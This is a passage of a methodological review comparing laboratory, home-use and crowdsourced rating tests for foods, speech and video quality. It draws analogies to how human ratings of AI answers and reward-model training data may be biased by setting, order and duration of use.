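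Dinnella and colleagues compared how much people liked five gluten-free breads in a laboratory and at home. Location had no significant effect on liking (p = 0.680) and no significant interaction with the bread (p = 0.706). However, 60 people rated the breads in the laboratory in 2018, and a different 60 rated new batches at home in 2020. If single ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, a comparison of this size would miss a 0.41-point difference between the settings for any one bread about four times in five. The laboratory group separated the breads slightly better. For instance, they liked one bread significantly less than the favourite, while the home group did not.

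In another part of the project, trained tasters in the laboratory narrowly succeeded in telling two lime flavours apart, while those at their office desks failed. The researchers suspect smells in the building, which belonged to a flavour manufacturer, and distraction by colleagues. The two groups were also mostly different people, which may have contributed. If the office caused the failure, the result suggests that a poorly controlled setting hides small differences between products before it hides large ones.

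Trained tasters with the right equipment can give almost the same ratings at home as in a laboratory. In *Sensory Evaluation of EVOO*, Bongartz, Popp and Retsch had a Swiss panel of nine and a German panel of eleven rate ten olive oils in both places. The homes had the same kind of equipment as the laboratories, including heaters to warm the oil and coloured glasses to hide it. Neither panel's scores differed significantly between the two places, and the Swiss panel's median scores for fruitiness, bitterness and pungency differed by at most half a point. But the tasters were rating the strength of flavours, which they had practised for years, not how much they enjoyed the oil.

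Untrained people can produce similar results at home and in a test facility when the task is simple. In *Home screening of taste and oral trigeminal function* (2024), young Israelis tasted paper strips flavoured sour, sweet, salty or bitter, and rated their intensity and pleasantness similarly in both settings. They took just under nine minutes on average in each, although individual times varied more at home. However, they identified strips with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, differently in the two settings.

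Paid annotators who rate AI answers at home are in a similar position to these participants, because a company still decides what they read, in what order and by what criteria. Bringing them into an office would probably change their ratings less than letting them rate answers to their own requests, though studies of food cannot establish this.

### Ordinary use and the differences between products

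Home and facility results differ more when participants have more freedom. Zhang, Jo and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of a central location test versus a home usage test*, asked consumers to rate vanilla protein drinks that people normally mix from powder. In the facility, 160 people received the drinks ready mixed, while participants at home mixed nine of the drinks themselves over three weeks. Liking scores were higher at home, but the same drinks ranked first and last in both settings. The facility test detected more differences between the drinks when the researchers averaged over all consumers. Thickness and astringency (a dry, puckering sensation) affected liking only at home.

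Either test would therefore have been enough to find the best drink. A manufacturer trying to improve a drink would have learned different things from the two tests, because only the home test would have drawn attention to its thickness. The smaller number of detectable differences could be due to either compression or noise, and a count of significant differences cannot show which.

*The influence of context upon consumer sensory evaluation of chicken-meat quality* (Kennedy, Stewart-Knox and colleagues, 2004) compared a home test with two laboratory tests, one under normal lighting and one under controlled lighting. People rated a corn-fed chicken product higher for flavour, texture and overall liking at home, and their ratings were more consistent there. Lighting did not change this pattern. This pilot study tested only one product, so it cannot show whether testing at home would change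 how several products rank.

In *Consumer acceptance of cheese, influence of different testing conditions* (Hersleth, Ueland and colleagues, 2005), 87 people rated six cheeses in a laboratory, at a central location and at home. Three groups did the tests in different orders. Neither the surroundings nor the amount of social contact significantly affected liking. The researchers suggest this may be because the cheeses were familiar, people had similar expectations in all three places, and nobody ate the cheese as part of a natural meal, even at home.

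The meta-analysis by Shi and colleagues covers the years in which both studies appeared but includes neither. Their results are in opposite directions, so it is hard to say how including them would have changed the average.

| Study | Products | How people tested at home | Liking at home | Differences between products at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 3 snack bars | Facility's procedure, unsupervised | About the same on average | Chocolate bar gained on the other two |
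| Dinnella and colleagues | 5 breads | Facility's procedure, supervised by video | No significant difference | Slightly harder to detect |
| Hersleth and colleagues | 6 cheeses | Without a natural meal | No significant difference | No significant change |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 protein drinks | Mixed their own drinks over three weeks | Higher | Fewer detected; same best and worst |
| Kennedy and colleagues | 1 chicken product | In the familiar setting of the home | Higher | Not measurable with one product |

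The table suggests that scores rise when people use a product more freely, but that being at home makes little difference by itself. However, the studies also differ in product, country and participants, so this is a reasonable guess and not a demonstrated effect.

An experiment with airline meals supports the idea that location affects ratings less than the circumstances of eating do. Wageningen researchers gave four meals to 242 people on the ground and 222 on a real flight. Some of those on the ground ate in an ordinary test laboratory. Others sat in rows of aircraft seats in a mock cabin, with boarding passes, engine noise and flight attendants serving the meals. Ratings in the mock cabin closely matched those on the flight. People in both cabins clearly preferred one of the meals, whereas all four scored about the same in the laboratory, according to Wageningen Food & Biobased Research's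 *Tests in real-life situation increase success rate product innovations*.

This is the opposite of the protein drink result, where the facility test detected more differences. A caterer who relied on the ordinary laboratory would have had little reason to choose one meal over another. The institute has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it has since built a room for simulating such situations. The comparison is still informative because the mock cabin changed the meals' surroundings while keeping them on the ground.

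### Why scores might be higher at home

Researchers most readily mention comfort as the explanation. The European Sensory Network suggests that people feel more at ease and more committed in their own homes. Shi and colleagues asked participants in both places about doubt, nervousness, apprehension, anxiety, worry and comfort, and found no significant difference in any. This may have been a weak test, because the facility admitted only one participant at a time during the pandemic and was probably calmer than usual. Comfort would also presumably raise scores for every product, which did not happen with the snack bars.

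People may also be less analytical at home. They found fewer faults there in the snack bar experiment, and Shi and colleagues cite a similar sign from a comparison of five flavoured chocolate bars, *Exploring differences between central located test and home use test* (Wendin, Åström and Ståhlbröst, 2015), in which people testing at home wrote far fewer comments than people in booths. But the snack bars' average liking was not clearly higher at home, as it should have been if finding fewer faults made people like products more. A less critical frame of mind may therefore explain why facilities are better at diagnosing faults, but not why home scores are sometimes higher.

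The input device may be a simpler explanation for the missing faults and comments, because typing a long answer or marking an exact point on a line takes more effort on a phone than on a larger screen. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people entered data accurately on different devices, but their own experiment cannot rule out this explanation, since participants switched from the facility's tablets to whatever devices they had at home. Lending everyone the same tablet would be an inexpensive way to find out.

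People may also prefer food they have prepared to their own taste. Rovai (2024), in *Oat Milk, Protein Beverages, Creamer, Gin*, tested part of this idea in a test facility. Separate groups of 120 to 127 people tasted four coffee creamers. One group received a fixed amount in their coffee, another poured as much as they liked, and a third used a "warm-up" method. The serving method did not significantly change which creamers people liked more. Letting people choose the amount therefore seems unlikely to change the ranking of creamers much, but this result does not show whether it raises the scores of all of them.

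Researchers have studied portion size less directly. Someone who sips a protein drink in a booth may hardly notice its thickness, while someone who finishes a glass at home has more time to enjoy it or tire of it. This would fit the finding that thickness and astringency affected liking only at home. However, the participants at home also mixed the drinks themselves, and poor mixing could change how thick a drink feels. Researchers therefore cannot separate the effect of portion size from the effect of mixing in this experiment.

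The first-sample advantage could raise home scores even if the home itself had no effect. Suppose the first product in each session gains 0.5 points, an invented figure. In a facility session of five products in balanced order, each product comes first for a fifth of the participants and gains 0.1 points on average. At home, with one product per session, every product comes first and gains 0.5. Home scores would then be 0.4 points higher, about as much as in the meta-analysis. The snack bar experiment had three products per session in both places, so this bias would have raised scores equally in each, and the average scores were indeed about equal.

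### Designs that can separate the explanations

An ordinary facility test and an ordinary home-use test differ in place, preparation, portion, schedule and device, so any of these could explain a rise in scores. An in-home controlled test helps separate the effect of place from the others. Comparing it with the facility test estimates the effect of place, provided that the device and the number of products per session stay the same. Comparing it with the home-use test estimates the effect of everything people do differently when left alone.

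Suppose a sauce averages 6.0 in a facility, 6.1 in an in-home controlled test and 6.5 in a home-use test. Place accounts for 0.1 of the difference and freedom of use for the other 0.4, assuming that freedom has the same effect in both places. To test this assumption, a fourth group could prepare and eat the sauce as they like in a realistic kitchen at the facility. If they average 6.4, freedom adds 0.4 in both places. If they average 6.0, freedom raises ratings only at home, perhaps because people there have the right side dishes or eat with their families.

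Further experiments can vary one part of the procedure while everyone stays in the same place. Researchers could give some participants a mouthful and others a full portion, both already prepared, to separate the effect of portion size from that of preparation. To test for an analytical frame of mind, they could ask half the participants only how much they like the product and ask the rest about its faults as well. If the questions make people critical, removing them should narrow the gap between facility and home ratings. *Variations in consumer acceptance, sensory engagement and method practicality* (Albiol Tapia and Lee, 2022) varied supervision in this way, comparing remote tests of cookies over live video, with a recorded video guide and with written instructions. *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings* (Yoon, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) varied location and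 the number of samples independently, which is necessary to test the first-sample explanation.

It helps to have the same people take part in every condition. Dinnella and colleagues recommend this after finding that their weakest comparison was between groups made up mostly of different people. But people may remember their earlier scores, so researchers need to balance the order of the settings and leave time between sessions, as the snack bar experiment did.

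Detecting a change in the order of products takes more people than detecting a general rise in scores. The snack bar results imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for single ratings after removing differences between people. If everyone rated the same three products in both places, about 50 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.4 points. The same chance of detecting a 0.4-point change in the gap between two particular products would require about 310 people. An experiment with 79 people can therefore find no general effect of location and still miss a change large enough to alter which of two similar products a company launches.

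## Number of items, order and length of use

Facility tests usually serve products minutes apart and home-use tests days apart. This difference in timing could change ratings even if the place had no effect, because people judge an item partly against what they have just rated. AI feedback varies in the same way. A paid annotator may compare dozens of answers in an afternoon, whereas the tenant with the broken boiler rates only one letter.

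### Contrast, fatigue and range

Contrast makes an item score lower after a good item and higher after a bad one. Fatigue, which in food tests includes dulled senses and a full stomach, affects the scores of items rated late in the session. Range-equalising bias is the tendency to spread scores over the whole scale, however similar the items are.

Researchers usually vary the order so that every item appears equally often in each position. Then, if fatigue lowers every item's average rating by the same amount, it doesn't affect comparisons between items. Balancing the order doesn't remove contrast effects, because the best item can only follow worse ones and the worst can only follow better ones, which widens the gap between their ratings. It doesn't remove range effects either, because every rater still sees the same set of items.

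Suppose a letter's score is a weighted average, with 75% of the weight on its usual score and 25% on its position in the batch, where the worst letter counts as 1 and the best as 5. In a batch whose usual scores run from 2.0 to 4.5, a letter that usually scores 4.0 would get 4.05, and one that usually scores 3.5 would get 3.48. In a batch whose usual scores run from 3.5 to 4.5, they would get 3.75 and 2.88. Both scores are lower in the second batch, and the gap between them grows from about 0.6 to 0.9 points. The order stays the same, but a company that required a score of 4.0 would accept the first letter in the first batch and reject it in the second.

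### Almond drinks and vegan ramen

Yoon and colleagues varied the place and the number of samples independently. They asked 322 young Korean women to rate almond drinks and 287 to rate vegan ramen. Everyone rated one target product, either by itself or along with other products, for a total of one, two or four drinks or one, three or five ramens. The laboratory groups tasted everything in one sitting, while the home groups tasted at most one product a day.

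People rated the target ramen 7.2 out of 9 on average when it was the only sample they tasted, and 6.4 when they also tasted two or four other samples. Where they tasted it had no detectable effect (p = 0.959). For the almond drink, neither the number of samples nor the place significantly changed overall liking.

Serving order affected scores in the laboratory but had no significant effect at home. In the laboratory, the target ramen scored 7.3 when it came first and 5.4 when it came fifth, but the target almond drink scored highest when it came last. People liked the target almond drink much more than the other drinks, so it probably benefited from following a worse one. They liked the five ramens about equally, so contrast probably had little effect, and they probably wanted a fifth serving of noodles less than the first. Only 46 people took the five-sample ramen test in the laboratory,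 so the 5.4 comes from about nine of them.

Participants chose their own groups, which weakens the comparison between tasting one ramen and tasting several. People who volunteer to taste five may differ from those who prefer one. Self-selection is less likely to explain the order effects, because the researchers assigned the order within each group.

Yoon and colleagues also conclude that the number of samples mattered more in the laboratory than at home. It significantly affected four of the five ramen ratings in the laboratory and two at home. But a direct test found no significant difference between the two places in its effect on overall liking for either product (p = 0.394 for the drink and 0.435 for the ramen). The evidence that order matters more in the laboratory is stronger, at least for the drink (p = 0.004). The likely reason is the interval between samples, but the laboratory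 groups also received smaller portions and didn't cook their own ramen. Serving one sample a day in the laboratory would show whether the interval is responsible.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt that home scores are higher only because each product comes first in its session. Among people who tasted a single almond drink, the drink scored 6.5 at home and 6.1 in the laboratory, even though it came first in both places.

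Lee and Lee compared schedules for rating food at home by sending the same six snacks to three groups of 100 people each. One group ate the snacks whenever and in whatever order they chose, the second followed a set order, and the third followed a set order and ate one snack roughly every two days. Liking did not differ significantly between the groups. But if individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, a comparison between groups of this size would fail to detect a 0.4-point difference for one snack more than half the time.

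The people who chose their own order tended to start with familiar snacks and leave the apple sauce, which Korean shops did not sell, until last. In a test without a set order, a low score for an unfamiliar product could therefore reflect when people ate it as well as how it tasted. Half of this group took nine days or more to finish, so the experiment is weak evidence about eating six snacks in one sitting.

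### The range of quality in speech tests

Range effects are easier to study with recordings than with food, because listeners do not get full and can all hear the same file. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started with an earlier test in which listeners rated clips from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesis systems, on a five-point scale. New listeners then rated clips from only the top half, quarter, eighth or sixteenth of those sources.

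In the original test, no clip from the top 11 sources received a 1. When people heard only clips from those 11 sources, they gave many 1s, and one system's average fell by 1.28 points. They still used the top of the scale more than the bottom, so they had only partly adjusted to the narrower range of quality.

The narrower test also separated good systems better. Of the 55 pairs of the top 11 sources, 2 differed significantly in the original test and 25 in the new one. Extra data explains little of this increase, since each source had 304 ratings in the original test and 384 in the new one. But the 384 ratings came from only 24 listeners, who each rated 16 clips per source, so a few people's tastes may have produced some of the significant differences.

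Kendall's rank correlation between the two tests was only 0.24 for these 11 sources, so about 21 of the 55 pairs changed order. Cooper and Yamagishi found that sources changed order only where they had not differed significantly in the original test. Much of the reordering may therefore be noise in the original ranking.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for a reversal that Lechler and Balić (2025) report in *MUSHRA-1S*. In a standard MUSHRA test, listeners rate several versions of a clip side by side, including a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately poor "anchor". Fatigue limits how many versions they can compare. The ITU recommends at most 12 and ideally 7, and Lechler and Balić find that 5 or 6 work best with crowd workers. MUSHRA-1S avoids this limit by presenting one system at a time with a fixed original and anchor.

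When Lechler and Balić used a low-quality anchor in this variant, the speech-compression program Stablecodec scored below another program, ESC, and a repeat of the test gave the same order. With a better anchor, Stablecodec scored above ESC. Lechler and Balić suspect that the particular distortions in the low-quality anchor caused the difference, but they cannot fully explain the result because Stablecodec also scored lower in an ordinary rating test without an explicit anchor.

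Range effects make scores from different years hard to compare. Cooper and Yamagishi note that Tacotron 2, a speech synthesis system, scored 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests differed in many ways, but scores would fall like this if listeners heard the system beside better and better competitors. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) advises researchers to include rival systems in their own listening test instead of quoting the rivals' published scores.

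Range bias can also affect models that predict ratings. According to *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024), a model trained without allowing for this bias may underestimate high-quality speech. The organisers of that challenge, a competition in predicting speech ratings, collected new ratings of existing clips in narrower tests. *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025) explains that they treated the new ratings as a different domain from the training data, even though the clips came from the same dataset.

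The same problem would arise for a reward model trained on scores that annotators gave to single answers in batches of differing quality. Pairwise preferences avoid most of this problem, but ratings of how much better one answer is than the other are probably more vulnerable to it. An annotator who has just seen several pairs in which one answer was far better may call a moderate difference "slight".

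### Repeating the same comparison

Asking people for the same preference twice can show how much it depends on the occasion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer used stored information about them and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68.0 per cent).

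When people had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again in 73.9 per cent of 46 comparisons. For "slightly better", the figure was 58.6 per cent of 29. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance. Some of the 24 changed ratings may also have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

A simple model shows what 68 per cent implies. Suppose there are no ties, and each rater has a settled preference that they express with probability q on each occasion, independently. The chance of choosing the same side twice is

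q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. About a fifth of single votes would then go against the rater's own settled preference. This is below the 30 per cent of swapped labels that Shen and colleagues' reward models largely tolerated.

Repeat agreement also understates the best accuracy a reward model could reach, because both of a rater's votes contain noise, while a perfect model's predictions would contain none. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8 per cent of preferences after the researchers kept only the "much better" votes. Raters repeated such votes 73.9 per cent of the time, which implies a q of about 0.85. A model that knew every settled preference would therefore match about 85 per cent of the votes, well above the 72.8 per cent reported.

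Raters seem more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference, but this measure of consistency is also more lenient. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would count a one-point move from "A slightly better" to "about the same" as a failure to repeat the choice.

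Neither result shows why people changed their ratings. They may have read less carefully, compared the answers with different nearby items, or changed their minds. Repeating some pairs within a session and others days later would help separate momentary noise from slower changes.

### First impressions and extended use

Home-use tests also give people time to get used to a product or tire of it. In *Food perception and emotion measured over time in-lab and in-home*, De Wijk, Kaneko and colleagues (2019) had 18 Dutch adults taste the same four foods on ten consecutive weekdays, alternating between a laboratory and their homes. Participants used their own laptops in both places, which removed one of the usual differences between the settings.

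Liking did not differ between the two places, and only a few ratings of taste, flavour or texture changed systematically over the ten days. But at home people ate faster, had higher heart rates and showed stronger facial expressions, including happiness, disgust and boredom. These measures also changed with repetition. They may reflect something that the ratings did not capture, but nobody knows whether a faster heartbeat predicts what people will keep eating. With 18 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in liking.

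The short test for perfume is the sniff test, which Goodman and Shalofsky describe in *To Sniff Or Not To Sniff?*. People smell one or more fragrances and give their opinion on the spot. *Improving consumer fragrance testing* finds that sniff tests and home use "can sometimes produce quite different conclusions", and recommends home use when a company needs to identify a winning fragrance. That finding does not show how often a sniff test would pick the wrong one. The two tests also differ in what people smell, because a perfume changes on the skin over several hours and people become less sensitive to a scent they live with.

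New Coke is a well-known story about the danger of short tests. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its main drink with a sweeter formula that had won blind taste tests. According to Damn Interesting's *The American Gustation Crisis of 1985*, tasters favoured it about 8 per cent more often than Pepsi and about 20 per cent more often than the original Coke. Customers protested, and the company brought back the old drink. The popular explanation is that sweetness appeals in a sip but becomes tiresome over a whole can.

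The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from professionals' recollections. All Access' *Pepsi's Taste Test and Coke's Choke* quotes Carol Dollard, a researcher who worked for Pepsi, as saying she often saw central location tests and long home tests give different results. In FreakyTrigger's *How to Rig a Taste Test* (2007), a market researcher asserts that Pepsi tends to win when people take a sip and Coke when they drink a small glass. Published ratings of the same colas from both a sip test and a home test are hard to find.

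Coke did better when tasters knew what they were drinking, according to Slate's *Pepsi Paradox* (2013), so a blind test could mislead a company even if every taster finished the can. But the article also points out that advertising doesn't easily explain the failure of New Coke, which was also sold as Coke. People may have resented losing a familiar drink. The case supports the claim that a blind taste test failed to predict sales, but it doesn't show that a longer test at home would have predicted them.

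### Rating an AI assistant over weeks

The AI experiment closest to a home-use test found that early ratings exaggerated a difference between versions of a model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal or colder and more formal. They assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

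In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and those of the cold ones had risen. People rated both about equally helpful throughout the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like a warm, relationship-seeking system in the long term.

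In this case the ranking stayed the same, but the size of the difference changed. The ranking of topics came closer to reversing. Emotional conversations were initially rated 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, and the gap shrank by 0.22 points per session. If it shrank at a constant rate, it reached zero at about the thirteenth session, and political conversations were rated slightly more engaging by the end of the month.

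Repeated use can also change how people rate an assistant, whichever version they use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had personal information about some of them but not others. How useful and competent people found it, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A company that compared experienced users of one version with newcomers to another could therefore mistake the effect of familiarity for a difference between the versions.

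Few studies yet follow ratings of an assistant for weeks, and most of the longer ones measure something else. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes a month-long study of daily use, run with OpenAI, but it examines whether people come to prefer sharing with an AI over sharing with a person. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) collected people's perceptions of a single chatbot each week for a month. The earlier studies reviewed in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lasted three to twelve weeks and mainly concerned attachment and friendship. To find out whether people's first impressions lead them to the right assistant for ordinary work, researchers would need to have people use two assistants for their own tasks and compare their preferences on the first day with those a month later.

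## Speech, image and video quality rated by crowds and in laboratories

In laboratory speech tests that follow the ITU's standard, Recommendation P.800, listeners sit in a quiet room and hear every clip through the same equipment at the same volume. Crowd workers can rate the same clips, but they use their own headphones or loudspeakers in whatever room they are in.

### What a worker's own equipment hides

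In *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test*, Naderi and Möller (2020) measured how much noise a room and a device can hide. They added white noise to German speech and asked people which of two clips sounded better. In one clip, the speech was always 50 decibels stronger than the noise. In the other, it started out 35 decibels stronger. The difference between the clips shrank after correct answers and grew after mistakes until it settled around the smallest difference the listener could reliably hear.

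Across the 19 people in the analysis, that difference averaged 9.9 decibels in a quiet room and 11.3 with street noise playing. The device mattered more, as listeners needed a difference of 12.4 decibels with loudspeakers, 10.1 with the laboratory's headphones and 9.3 with their own. Results for the two kinds of headphones did not differ significantly, so people's own headphones seem good enough for hearing faint noise. With a clip at 39 decibels, the average listener could reliably hear the extra noise through headphones but not through loudspeakers.

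Naderi and Möller then had 93 crowd workers rate speech with twelve kinds of degradation, after a short version of the same listening check. Workers who failed the check gave noisy speech higher scores than those who passed, and gave speech at low volume lower scores. Both groups scored the undamaged speech about as highly as laboratory listeners had. Careless clicking would have lowered that score, so the pattern suggests that rooms and devices caused the differences. The effect of the setting therefore depends on what is being rated, which is called an item-by-setting interaction. A noisy room favours a system that leaves a faint hiss over one that plays speech too softly, and adding more raters in such rooms does not remove this bias.

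Small screens can hide fine compression damage in a similar way, because they shrink the picture, including the blocks and blurred edges left by compression. Fora Soft, a video software company, notes in a guide to crowdsourced testing that a phone held upright cannot be used to judge a 4K clip. The guide also describes a 2025 preprint on workers who took part through remote-desktop connections, which compress the video again before it reaches the worker. Even careful workers may then mark a system down for damage it did not cause.

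### The P.808 procedure

ITU-T's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), usually known as Recommendation P.808, sets out how to run a speech test with crowd workers. Like the previous edition (ITU-T, 2018), it presents the method as complementary to laboratory tests. *Towards speech quality assessment using a crowdsourcing approach* (Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues, 2020) summarises the 2018 procedure, which divides the work into a qualification job, a training job and a series of short rating jobs.

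| Step | What happens | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | The platform selects workers with a good record, who answer questions about language, hearing and equipment | People outside the intended group | People who guess which answers lead to paid work |
| Hearing test | Workers type digits that they hear through noise | Hearing loss, and sometimes poor equipment | Mild hearing loss, if the digits are too clear |
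| Training | Workers rate clips that cover the full range of quality | Unfamiliarity with the scale | Forgetting after a long break |
| Headphone check | Workers add up digits that alternate between left and right | A missing or broken earpiece | Stereo loudspeakers, which also play both sides |
| Room check | Workers choose the better of two similar clips, four times | Background noise, loudspeakers and inattention | Noise that starts after the check |
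| Trapping question | A voice interrupts a clip and asks for a particular answer | People who are not listening | People who listen but judge carelessly |
| Gold question | Workers rate a clip whose quality the experimenter already knows | People who misjudge obvious cases | Poor judgement of small differences |
| Data screening | The experimenter removes failed submissions and looks for odd patterns | Identical answers or implausible speed | Random answers that vary enough to look normal |

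The recommendation allows other room checks, such as measuring noise through the microphone or asking the worker. In the version with four pairs, workers can also answer that they hear no difference, and three correct answers are enough to pass. Someone who chose at random would pass about one time in nine. Workers set a comfortable volume before they start rating and cannot change it while they rate.

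A room check with four pairs adds eight clips to a job that typically contains about twelve clips to rate. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, let a successful room check remain valid for 30 minutes, which reduced total working time by 40 per cent. However, a room that was quiet during the check can become noisy while the person is still rating.

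### Agreement in ranking and in absolute score

Naderi and Cutler validated their software on 200 English clips from an ITU dataset. The clips covered 50 kinds of degradation, each with 96 laboratory votes. The researchers collected about 260 crowd votes for each kind, then repeatedly drew 96 at random to match the laboratory count. The average scores from the crowd and the laboratory correlated at 0.954.

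Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues used three other datasets, each with workers from a different platform. The table gives the rank correlation between crowd and laboratory scores, and the typical error (root mean squared error) before and after fitting a straight line from one set of scores to the other.

| Crowd test | Kinds of degradation | Crowd votes per kind | Rank correlation | Typical error before fitting | Typical error after fitting |
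|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naderi and Cutler, Amazon Mechanical Turk | 50 | 96 | 0.923 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Three-platform comparison, Amazon Mechanical Turk | 48 | 217 | 0.971 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Three-platform comparison, Clickworker | 50 | 102 | 0.891 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Three-platform comparison, Microworkers | 72 | 97 | 0.930 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

In the three-platform comparison, the Amazon test came closest to the laboratory's ranking but furthest from its absolute scores. On the fitted line, a crowd score of 4.0 corresponded to a laboratory score of only about 3.5. That offset would mislead anyone checking whether a system meets a required laboratory score. Correcting it requires laboratory scores for some of the same material, so that a line can be fitted.

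More votes improve the ranking more than the absolute scores. *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity* estimated the effect by repeatedly sampling different numbers of votes from the three platforms, and recommends 60 to 100 votes for each kind of degradation. For the Amazon data, curves that Naderi and colleagues later fitted to such samples imply that increasing the number of votes from 10 to 100 raises the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.97. The typical error falls only from 0.55 to 0.49 before the straight-line correction, but from 0.28 to 0.18 after it.

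Noise in the two sets of scores probably accounts for less than half of the error that remains after the correction. The published confidence intervals suggest that noise alone would produce a typical error of about 0.07 on Amazon and 0.11 on Clickworker and Microworkers. Removing it leaves item-by-setting interactions (differences between settings that vary from item to item) with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on Amazon and 0.3 on the other two platforms. Interactions of 0.3 would often change the order of systems of similar quality. These estimates are rough because a few dozen listeners gave many votes each, so the noise may be larger than the intervals suggest.

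Repeating a crowd test can also change the order of systems with similar scores. Naderi and Cutler ran the same test on five days, with different workers each time, to compare four programs that remove background noise from speech. Scores from different runs correlated at 0.994 on average. The same programs came first and last in every run, but the middle two each ranked higher in two runs and tied in the remaining run. Overall score levels also shifted between runs, and measuring each program against the unprocessed speech removed most of that shift.

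### Faults that crowds and laboratories judge differently

Narrowband speech, which contains only the frequencies of a traditional telephone call, sometimes scores lower with crowds than in laboratories. In *Robustness in Speech Quality Assessment and Temporal Training Expiry*, Polzehl, Naderi and colleagues asked 95 people in Germany to rate 200 clips on their phones or tablets, through headphones. Average scores for individual clips correlated at 0.92 with laboratory scores, but 17 of the 19 kinds of narrowband degradation scored lower with the crowd, 5 of them significantly.

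Some narrowband speech also scored lower than in the laboratory in two other crowd tests of the same clips, so chance is an unlikely explanation. These were the Clickworker test and a phone experiment that Naderi and colleagues reported to the ITU in 2017. Naderi and colleagues suggested background noise, playback through phones and inexperienced raters as possible causes. The laboratory scores date from 2008, so the crowd may also have been used to better sound than the laboratory's raters were. But none of these explanations applies in every case, because Naderi and Möller's workers gave narrowband speech from another 2008 dataset almost the same scores as the laboratory had.

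Evidence about lost data packets is also mixed. Polzehl and colleagues found no significant difference between crowd and laboratory ratings for 26 kinds of degradation with packet loss, or for 8 with different bitrates, and concluded that crowds can judge both reliably. But they used only four clips of each kind, so their test could have missed fairly large differences. In the Microworkers test, the crowd's ratings for nine kinds of degradation differed from the laboratory's by more than half a point after correction. Seven of the nine involved packet loss, and the crowd rated all seven higher. In the Clickworker test, which used the same clips as Polzehl and colleagues, the crowd also rated a low-bitrate recording more than half a point higher than the laboratory did.

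On Amazon, the crowd and laboratory scores differed by more than half a point for only one of the 48 kinds of degradation, speech that was 20 decibels too quiet, which the crowd scored lower. Naderi and colleagues attribute this close agreement to stricter screening, since only the Amazon test used both a digit test for hearing and the four-pair room check. This is plausible, but the Amazon test also had different clips and more than twice as many votes for each kind of degradation. Testing the effect of the screening would require using the same clips and platform with and without it.

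### How much the checks help

The phone experiment reported to the ITU used 179 workers to compare three kinds of trapping question with no trapping question. In the first kind, a recorded voice said that the team wanted people to work carefully and asked for a particular answer. In the second, workers heard an animal in one of the clips and had to identify it immediately. In the third, they had to say at the end of the job which animals they had heard.

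| Trapping question | Rank correlation with laboratory | Typical error | Submissions that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | 0.43 | – |
| Message about careful work | 0.909 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Animal, identified immediately | 0.897 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Animals, recalled at the end | 0.909 | 0.39 | 46 |

The message worked about as well as the harder memory test, with only two submissions rejected. If the improvement is real, people must have worked more carefully, because removing two submissions could hardly have changed the averages. Naderi and colleagues recommend such messages for this reason.

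The evidence for an improvement is weaker than the reported significance suggests. With the message, the crowd's confidence interval overlapped the laboratory's for 35 of the 50 kinds of degradation, compared with 27 without a trap (p = 0.023). That calculation treats the 27 as exact, and allowing for chance in both groups raises the p-value to about 0.10, although a test that paired the two groups' results for each degradation might be more sensitive. The group without traps also completed fewer ratings, which would lower its correlation slightly.

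Gold questions and room checks seem to identify less reliable ratings. In Naderi and Cutler's five runs, average scores correlated between runs at 0.995 for submissions that passed the gold question and 0.824 for those that failed. For the room check, the figures were 0.994 and 0.855. These comparisons exaggerate the benefit because far fewer submissions failed than passed, which made the averages for failed submissions noisier. If 11 per cent failed, their averages would be about 2.8 times as noisy as those for submissions that passed, even if the workers had rated just as carefully.

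How much a room check helps also depends on its difficulty. In the strictest version that Naderi and Möller analysed, ratings from workers who passed had a correlation of 0.980 with laboratory ratings, compared with 0.920 for those who failed. In another version, the two groups' correlations were almost equal, at 0.953 and 0.955. The test included only twelve kinds of degradation, so a few unusual scores could account for much of this variation, and the results give little guidance on the best threshold.

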